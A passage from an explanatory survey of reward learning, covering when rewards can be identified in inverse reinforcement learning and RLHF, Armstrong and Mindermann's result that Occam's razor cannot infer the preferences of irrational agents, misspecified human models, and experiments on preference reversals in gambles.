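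Cooperation doesn't remove the need for varied environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones. It also discusses a proposal in which a person and a machine act together so that the person can help the machine learn the reward. If they face only one task, the reward can still be unidentifiable.

### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

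Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A kind of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result when used for that purpose.

The table shows their results for unlimited data from a single environment. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one of Ana's walks. "Noisy" means that better options are more likely to be chosen, with probabilities given by an exponential formula like the one in the Bradley–Terry model.

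| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, if the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
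| Noisy comparisons that also include parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons that also include parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy behaviour reveals more about a person's reward function than optimal behaviour does. If Ana always does what is best for her, she goes out every day whether the walk is worth 10 or 0.1. If her choices are noisy, she goes out more often when the walk is worth more.

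Shifting reward between the possible results of an action is harmless until the probabilities change. Suppose a bus from the hotel takes Ana to the park or the bookshop with equal probability. Give the ride a reward of 10 + x if it ends at the park and −x if it ends at the bookshop. The expected reward is 5 whatever x is, so her decisions about the bus can't reveal x. Now the operator changes the route, and the bus goes to the park 90% of the time. The expected reward becomes

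0.9 × (10 + x) − 0.1 × x = 9 + 0.8x

which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that depend on where a step ends. If a program learns such a reward from behaviour in one environment, the data place no limit on its estimate for any action whose results have different probabilities in the next environment. Even a slight difference between a simulator and the real world is enough.

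If the program stays in the same environment and only needs an optimal policy, nearly all these kinds of data are enough. A guide that will only repeat Ana's original walk can use either reward function. The exception is error-free comparisons in an environment that involves chance, because the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which gamble is better.

Some uses of a reward function depend on more than its optimal policy. In RLHF, the scale of the rewards also matters, because there is a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

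### What Bradley–Terry comparisons identify

Bradley–Terry comparisons identify rewards up to a constant, and the scale of those rewards depends on how much noise is assumed in people's choices. Skalse and colleagues make that assumption explicit by multiplying the reward gap in the formula by β (beta), which measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. Even unlimited comparisons determine only the product of β and the gap. A 73% preference for one option over another fits a gap of 1 if β is 1 and a gap of 2 if β is 0.5, so developers have to assume a value for β, usually 1, to calculate the gap.

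In RLHF, raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant added to the reward can differ between prompts without changing which response is best for each one. With trajectories, it may also be unclear which steps earned the reward. If every trajectory starts in the same state, shaping changes all their totals by the same amount, so we can't learn how the total is divided among the steps by comparing whole trajectories. We can learn this by comparing parts of trajectories, because a rater may then compare a single step with an empty trajectory, whose total is zero.

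Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones because a rater's error rate shows how much two options differ in reward. But this works only if the formula used to infer the reward correctly describes how people make errors. If nobody knows how they err, more reward functions fit the same comparisons.

### Learning from a second environment or a deadline

Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data narrows the set of possible reward functions if each kind rules out some that the other allows. But most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar sets of reward functions possible, so changing the environment is more promising.

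Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much a change of environment can reveal. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose weight λ (lambda) is known, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Suppose π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Every reward function that fits this behaviour has the form

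reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

The function v gives the total value of being in each situation, including the bonus, and it can be any function. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each situation.

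The free numbers arise because the agent's choices depend on an action's immediate reward combined with the value of where it leads. Observing the agent at two discount rates can separate the two. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9. Going out is then worth 10 whether the reward is 10 for the market, one step away, or 11.1 for the park, two steps away. If λ is 5, she goes out on 88% of days in either case. If her discount factor falls to 0.5, she still goes out on 88% of days for the market, but on only 75% for the park.

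Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward function under two discount rates or in two environments identifies that function up to an additive constant, if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. The scale is identified only because λ is known. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the agent's policy can cause large errors in the reward.

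A deadline can replace a second environment. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study an agent of the same kind in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). As Cao and colleagues describe this work, the agent has a fixed number of steps, its rewards don't change, and the result of each action is certain. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. Its earlier choices then show how it values what comes later.

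Even with a deadline, the layout of the environment matters, because the agent must be able to reach every situation in the same number of steps. If Ana's route always alternated between indoor and outdoor places, a bonus for every indoor place and a matching deduction for every outdoor one would affect all her routes equally, so her choices couldn't reveal either. This problem doesn't arise if she can wait at her starting point and reach every other place from there, and the deadline allows at least one step more than the most distant place requires.

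### What uncertain decisions reveal

Uncertainty about the facts can also make preferences easier to identify. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected cost is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it. Treatment is therefore better when q is greater than c.

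If the tests are always conclusive, the probability of a heart attack, q, is either 0 or 1. Every doctor then treats the patients who are having a heart attack and sends the others home, whether the doctor's treatment threshold, c, is 0.1 or 0.9, so even unlimited observations would reveal nothing about c. But if a doctor treats patients at a 21% risk and not at 19%, c must be between 0.19 and 0.21. Such a doctor considers a missed heart attack about four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

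To estimate c to within ε, an observer needs on the order of 1/(p·ε) decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and estimating c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. Without uncertainty, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

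The observer must know the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor sees. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can recover c exactly even if the doctor ignores some of the information, under certain assumptions about which decision rules the doctor considers.

### Comparisons with several objectives

A single reward function can't represent someone who finds two options impossible to rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow raters four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. Each option has a separate utility for each of several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is more likely to prefer the option with the higher total utility, and more likely to call the options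 incomparable when one is much better on some objectives and much worse on others.

With unlimited answers to suitably varied comparisons, a learner can determine the total utility of every option, up to a constant. It can't fully determine the separate objectives, because the probabilities of the four answers depend only on the total difference between the options and on how widely the differences vary across objectives. With two objectives, the learner can't tell which is which. It also can't tell a severe conflict from a mild one that the rater is very sensitive to.

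With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same responses. For example, suppose one option is ahead by 2 on one objective and behind by 1 on each of the other two. A second option is ahead by about 1.73 on one objective, behind by the same amount on another and level on the third. Both sets of differences add up to zero and have the same spread, so raters would respond to both options in the same way.

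A program that maximises the total can ignore this ambiguity, because the answers always identify the policy with the highest total. With two objectives, a program can also use other weights, and its policy will still be best for some weighting of the true objectives. With three, Drago and colleagues can guarantee this only for weights that are close to equal. With other weights, another policy may be better on all three true objectives, though only by a limited amount.

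## Inferring preferences when the person's errors are unknown

Ana always orders tea when she could have coffee. The obvious explanation is that she prefers tea and orders what she prefers. She might also prefer coffee and always order the drink she likes less, or she might order tea out of habit, regardless of which drink she prefers.

An observer who knows how Ana turns her preferences into choices can rule out the wrong explanations. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods take this knowledge for granted by assuming that people choose the best option, or that they choose better options more often according to a known formula. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead and giving too much weight to what they can have today. Nobody has a complete model of these errors.

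Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals about a person's reward function if the observer assumes nothing about the errors. They call the link between the two a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If Ana has reward function R, planner p and policy π, then

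p(R) = π

The observer can see π but neither p nor R.

### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can return that policy for every reward function.

To see how this affects an observer, suppose Ana prefers either tea to coffee or coffee to tea. The table shows what she would order under each of the four possible planners.

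| Planner | If she prefers tea | If she prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the drink she prefers | Tea | Coffee |
| Orders the drink she likes less | Coffee | Tea |
| Always orders tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always orders coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

Ana orders tea, which rules out four of the eight combinations and leaves two in each column. An observer who first treated all eight as equally likely thought there was a 50% chance that she preferred tea, and still thinks so after seeing her order. The same holds for any finite number of policies and reward functions, because each reward function leads to the observed policy under the same number of planners.

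Watching Ana in other cafés doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Amin and Singh could remove much of the ambiguity about an agent's rewards by changing its environment, but they knew that the agent always acted optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption.

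### Half of the worst possible regret

An assistant that acts for Ana has no safe policy if it knows nothing about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 could be the true one, then every policy the assistant could follow has, under at least one of these functions, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any such function.

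Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let Bad be a policy that has this regret under a reward function R. The best policy under R then earns M more than Bad. If the assistant's policy earns at least M/2 less than the best one, its regret under R is at least M/2. Otherwise, it earns at least M/2 more than Bad. In that case, if the sign of every reward is reversed, Bad earns at least M/2 more than the assistant's policy, so the assistant's regret is again at least M/2.

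For example, if the right drink is worth 1 to Ana and the wrong one −1, ordering the wrong drink has a regret of 2, the largest possible. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink she prefers, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

This is a worst-case result, so an assistant that orders tea won't necessarily do badly. By copying Ana, the assistant would do exactly as well as she does without any theory of her preferences, but it would also copy her mistakes. Developers try to infer reward functions because they want systems that do better than the people they learn from, or that can act in situations those people have never faced.

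### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The theorem allows any planner, including absurd ones. Researchers usually get around such results by favouring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

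Three explanations fit any behaviour. In the first, Ana cares about nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, she gets −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

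A program that outputs one of these explanations needs a description of Ana's policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation contains her policy, which can be recovered by applying the planner to the reward function. The three empty explanations are therefore among the shortest possible.

A sensible explanation would include what Ana enjoys and which mistakes she makes. The usual weighting halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if this one took 100 bits more than an empty explanation, it would be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

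Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Every planner has a reverse, which treats each reward as its negative. If Ana's planner and reward function explain her behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the negative of the reward function, because the two changes cancel out. These changes lengthen the program by only two minus signs, so even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, one in which Ana wants the exact opposite would be almost as simple.

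Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve it. The explanation that rewards Ana for doing what she does would be slow if it had to work out her policy again for every action it considered, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that can read the reward function's code avoids this repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because one empty explanation could cover half of all situations and another could cover the rest.

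Even if two theories of a person's preferences predict the person's behaviour perfectly, it matters which is right, because a system might act on them and they would lead it to help in very different ways. In physics, it doesn't matter which of two theories is right if they always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short post about the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory. In the discussion below the post, one reader imagines an AI that sees someone drink coffee and decides this is a mistake, because the person would like to do without it. Another AI might decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since people who try heroin then behave as if they want it.

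### What the paper proves and what it argues

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In some languages, the program "0" could encode the sensible explanation while all the others need enormous programs. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only those they call reasonable. In a reasonable language, turning any explanation into one of the empty ones, or into its reverse, adds at most a small constant c to the length of the shortest program. For these languages, they prove that the empty explanations are at most c longer than the shortest one and that reversing an explanation changes its length by at most c.

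These proofs depend heavily on the definition. They are interesting because ordinary programming languages seem to meet it. For example, choosing the action with the highest reward takes a simple loop. But the paper gives no value for c, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but haven't proved, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. Their arguments are mostly informal. One is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to account for such differences.

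This argument isn't enough, because someone's policy already includes how much they would pay for chocolate. The sensible explanation has to contain information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Choosing one explanation means settling such disagreements, which takes extra information. They also point out that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from errors, though this is weaker evidence.

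The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible explanation were as short as the empty ones, simplicity would still give no reason to choose the sensible explanation over the empty ones or over its own reverse. The conjecture matters only for whether a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer.

NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer praised it for giving a theoretical reason to study human irrationality. Another thought the regret bound added little to the earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, and objected that the submitted version assumed without justification that the sensible explanation was complex. The authors' reply on complexity convinced this reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still advised emphasizing the regret bound less and the simplicity result more.

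The remaining reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people, and argued that existing methods perform well enough even though they can't recover the true reward. The lack of experiments doesn't affect the theorems, which hold for any behaviour, but it leaves the conjecture with little direct support.

Whether existing methods perform well enough depends on the goal. A system can match human performance by predicting what people do. To do better, it needs information about which of their actions are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't provide that. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, even given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any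 sequence of observations.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour could establish. Two examples are "people usually choose what they prefer" and "paying more for chocolate because of a social security number is a mistake".

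These assumptions can change what a system learns from its own influence on people. If an advert manipulates Ana into buying a coffee machine, a system that assumes she is always rational will infer that she wanted one, while a system that assumes people act against their interests after manipulative adverts will not. Both assumptions fit her behaviour before and after the advert.

People constantly judge what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Developers could try to build the same assumptions into a machine.

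This reply is strong for extreme cases and weaker for ordinary ones. Nobody seriously believes that Ana tries to get what she likes least, that she cares about nothing, or that her only wish is to do exactly what she does, so those three explanations can be ruled out. But people do disagree about whether someone who works late every night is ambitious or can't stop, and in such cases a system would need to know whether to help or intervene.

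Opposite preferences can also lead a rational person to the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but Alice acts rationally under both.

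An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell what she wants. If her decision depends on the cards, she probably wants the money. If it depends on Bob's confidence, she probably wants him to win. But the observer would have to work out which part of her reasoning represents the chance of winning, because nothing in her brain labels it.

Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and she may be lying or mistaken. Comparing what people do with what they approve of can still be useful, since the two may have different biases. For example, people tend to favour the present more in their actions than in the preferences they state. The comparison shows that the two conflict, but deciding which is closer to what the person wants still requires an assumption.

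### When the model of the person is nearly right

Accepting an approximate reward function does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the reward functions that fit Ana's behaviour include complete opposites. But a system with a nearly correct model of her errors might still infer a nearly correct reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that inferring a reward function from a person's actions can fail badly when the model of the person is wrong. They represent the reward function as a list of numbers, and a program chooses the numbers that make the person's observed actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to the probability the model gives it, averaged over the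 person's actions.

Suppose Ana likes cold showers and sets the temperature with a dial that runs from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). In a band near 0.9 that is only a trillionth of the dial wide, she is a billion times more likely to choose each setting than a program's model predicts. She lands in this band less than once in a thousand showers, so the model describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But the one shower the program sees is one of these, and it concludes that she likes hot showers.

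This is a version of an example from Hong and colleagues. They prove that when actions are continuous, a person like this exists for any set of observations and any model, no matter how small we require the model's error to be. For such a person, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

Such a person is very unlikely to exist, since the habit has to coincide exactly with the observed actions. Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their preferences:

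expected squared error in the reward numbers ≤ (2/c) × expected error of the model

The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability falls as the rewards move away from the values that best explain the action. The condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the squared error.

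Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the condition fails. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee in such a case could draw a disastrous conclusion without noticing. Checking the condition requires knowing how the person's behaviour would change if their preferences changed, which an observer of behaviour does not know.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues apply it to people who give too little weight to the future. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, their formula guarantees only that the model's error is at most 80. A model with an error of 80 would typically underestimate the probability of the person's actions by a factor of e⁸⁰, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

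Their experiments gave better results than this worst-case calculation suggests. In one set, a simulated person moved around a grid with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. The person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or try to reach a more distant goal, whose value the program had to infer. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were too impatient. On all three grids, small errors in the program's model led to only small errors in the inferred value.

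Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play had to infer the pad's position from a policy that imitated the players. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model, the program's estimate improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and the researchers could improve its model because they knew both the correct answer and how the players behaved.

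### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the stricter question of which errors in a model of a person's behavior leave the inferred reward function exactly as useful as the true one. They assume unlimited data and study three common models. In the optimal model, a person always takes the best action. The Boltzmann model uses the exponential formula for noisy choices, where β is the person's reliability. The third model, which Cao and colleagues also use, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

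| Model that the program assumes | Errors that leave the best policy correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | The model can't recover this ranking even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value of β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

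The Boltzmann model handles mistakes much better than the optimal one. If Ana makes unusual mistakes but still chooses the best action most often, a program using the Boltzmann model will learn what is best for her. But if she makes the same mistake more often than not, the program will treat the mistake as her preference.

None of the models can guarantee the right result if the program makes wrong assumptions about how much Ana discounts the future or where she thinks her actions lead. Suppose she can have a treat worth 5 now or one worth 10 a step later. If her discount factor is 0.5, she values both at 5 today and chooses each half the time. A program that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the later treat is worth about 5.6, because 0.9 × 5.6 is about 5. It therefore rates the two options equally, but with the true rewards and a factor of 0.9, waiting would be worth 9, compared with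 5 for the treat now.

Skalse and Abate point out that their test is all or nothing. A program whose discount factor is slightly wrong fails it, even though its policies would presumably be close to the best ones. Hong and colleagues' result for impatient people lends some support to that presumption, under their smoothness condition. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much error a given mistake in the model causes.

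A program might also learn the person's errors from data instead of assuming them. One attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as promising, starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. This starting point is a normative assumption because it favours explanations in which people are roughly rational. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from a person's behaviour across several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

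### People who are still learning

People may make fewer mistakes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers. The service has a record of what she watches but not of how much she enjoys it.

The first assumption is only that the user's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where one choice doesn't affect the next, the service can predict that whatever she chose last is best. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the service's total regret from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the limit on hers. For example, if her total regret after 10,000 films is at most 100, the service's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

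A streaming service can't learn how much a user prefers one genre to another from her viewing choices alone. A user who has always watched thrillers may care about nothing else, or she may like all genres equally. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so the error in the estimated rewards may not shrink over time.

With a stronger assumption, the service can learn the whole reward function. Suppose the user follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, but acts on her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually become accurate. The service can then count how often she chooses each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method approaches zero if she learns quickly enough and keeps choosing every genre often enough. Their results are purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that real people may not fit the Boltzmann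 model even after they have learned their rewards.

This approach doesn't require a list of the user's mistakes, but it assumes that her later choices are better than her earlier ones. Someone who slowly becomes addicted to gambling also settles into a stable pattern, so behaviour alone can't show whether a person has discovered what she likes or lost control.

### People with limited attention

In RLHF, people compare answers that may differ in ways they don't notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two reasons raters might split 50–50 between two answers. The answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that is hard to spot. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

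Xing adds two terms to that model. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over another becomes

default + attention × difference in reward

where the default covers influences such as the order or format of the answers. Attention can vary from one comparison to the next. If it is zero, the choice reveals nothing about the difference in reward.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers incorrectly even when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see next to B but not next to A. The Bradley–Terry model, which must give each answer a single score, scores B highest because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

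If the defaults are zero and raters always pay some attention, the majority in each comparison still identifies the better answer, so we can recover the ranking A, B, C, but not the sizes of the gaps. If the defaults can take any value, Xing shows that every set of rewards fits the same choices, much as every reward function fits the same policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

More comparisons help only if raters pay attention. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Under Xing's formula, the developer needs at least 4 comparisons if attention is 1 and at least 325 if attention is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of comparisons is enough.

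Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds came from cycles, which no set of scores for the models can represent, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only random noise caused cycles. The difference is statistically significant, but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine different users and prompts, and pooling them can also create cycles.

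Response times might help distinguish close comparisons from those that raters didn't examine properly. Xing studied an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times gave more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Xing could check this against the true differences because the experimenters had set the angles. When raters compare answers from a language model, a fast choice could mean that the difference was obvious or that the rater never looked for the error. Developers would therefore need an assumption about how raters spend their time before they could interpret response times.

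## Whether people have a precise preference to report

All the methods described so far assume that a person's preference exists before the first question. For example, a program might search for the sure sum that Ana likes exactly as much as a coin toss for $100. If such a sum exists, she should arrive at the same figure whether she names it or reveals it by choosing between the toss and various amounts of cash. Since 1971, experiments with gambles have given reasons to doubt this.

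### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male students pairs of gambles like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two gambles are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first said which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They knew that all the gambles were imaginary.

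Someone who would rather play the safe bet should also ask a higher price for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked a higher price for the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet. Students who had chosen the long shot asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

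Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the safe-bet choices they later reversed averaged 3.10, compared with 3.06 for those they didn't reverse.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly affects the price of a bet that almost always pays $4, but it inflates the price of one that pays $16 a third of the time. The students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly.

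In another experiment, 14 students played for real money. The researchers took them through each decision three times and reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave the final one. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who preferred a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points to an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He made this choice three times, yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet, and then buying the safe bet from him for 400. He would again hold no bets but have 150 fewer points, and the trader could repeat the cycle.

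The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how they would lose points in trades based on their answers. The other two insisted that their original answers were what they really felt.

### Why simple random error is not enough

Suppose that every student has a true preference but sometimes makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and allow one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let a be the proportion of cases in which the safe bet comes out ahead in both tasks and d the proportion in which the long shot does. Let b and c be the proportions of the two kinds of reversal. Both error rates then cancel out, leaving

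p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the experiment with 173 students, a was 8.5%, d was 45.9%, b was 42.5% and c was 3.1%, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half. So no combination of true preferences and errors of this kind fits the data exactly, either in this experiment or in Lichtenstein and Slovic's other two.

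The argument assumes that a student is equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet he prefers. If students mostly err by overpricing bets, and overprice long shots more, their answers could still come from a stable preference.

### Practice and other ways of asking

Economists at first expected preference reversals to disappear or become much less common under stronger incentives and stricter controls. Grether and Plott (1979) held this view, as Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* But the reversals persisted, and many later experiments replicated them. Some researchers suspected that the method of paying participants caused the reversals, but experiments with other payment methods also produced them.

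Markets had more effect. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for gambles in a second-price auction, where the price depends on other people's bids, not the winner's own. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds with immediate feedback, bids generally agreed with choices, and the predicted reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind. When people priced the gambles alone, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth.

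The agreement between bids and choices fits at least two interpretations. The auction may have helped people discover what the gambles were worth to them. Or bidders may have seen the market price and moved towards it, in which case the auction partly created the values it appeared to reveal.

Loomes and Pogrebna got rid of most reversals without a market by inferring each gamble's value from repeated choices instead of stated prices. People's choices varied from one occasion to the next, but the inferred values mostly agreed with direct choices between the gambles, and the remaining reversals were few and small. When the same people stated their prices directly, they showed a very strong pattern of reversals and overvalued all the gambles.

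This is good evidence that much of the problem lies in asking for a price. Governments sometimes use what people say they would pay for environmental improvements to decide which projects to fund, and Loomes and Pogrebna warn that this could favour projects that citizens wouldn't choose.

In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) gave people cash and asked what chance of winning a prize would persuade them to give up the cash. People reversed their preferences less often when they answered with a probability than with a price, and a model of random choice could account for the remaining reversals.

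But Collins and James also found that people who made more errors within a task sometimes had fewer reversals between tasks, so a low reversal rate doesn't prove that someone has a well-defined preference. They also used each task to estimate how averse people were to risk, and the estimates from different tasks were uncorrelated. Someone who looked cautious when naming prices might not look cautious when naming probabilities. A travel agent who wanted to know how Ana feels about standby tickets could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how he asked.

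### Asking the same moral question again

A simpler test is to ask the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly dependents they had. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

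Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. To make them harder to recognise, the researchers changed the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right. They then calculated stability, the percentage of times a participant gave their own more common answer. Someone who answered at random would score a little over 50%.

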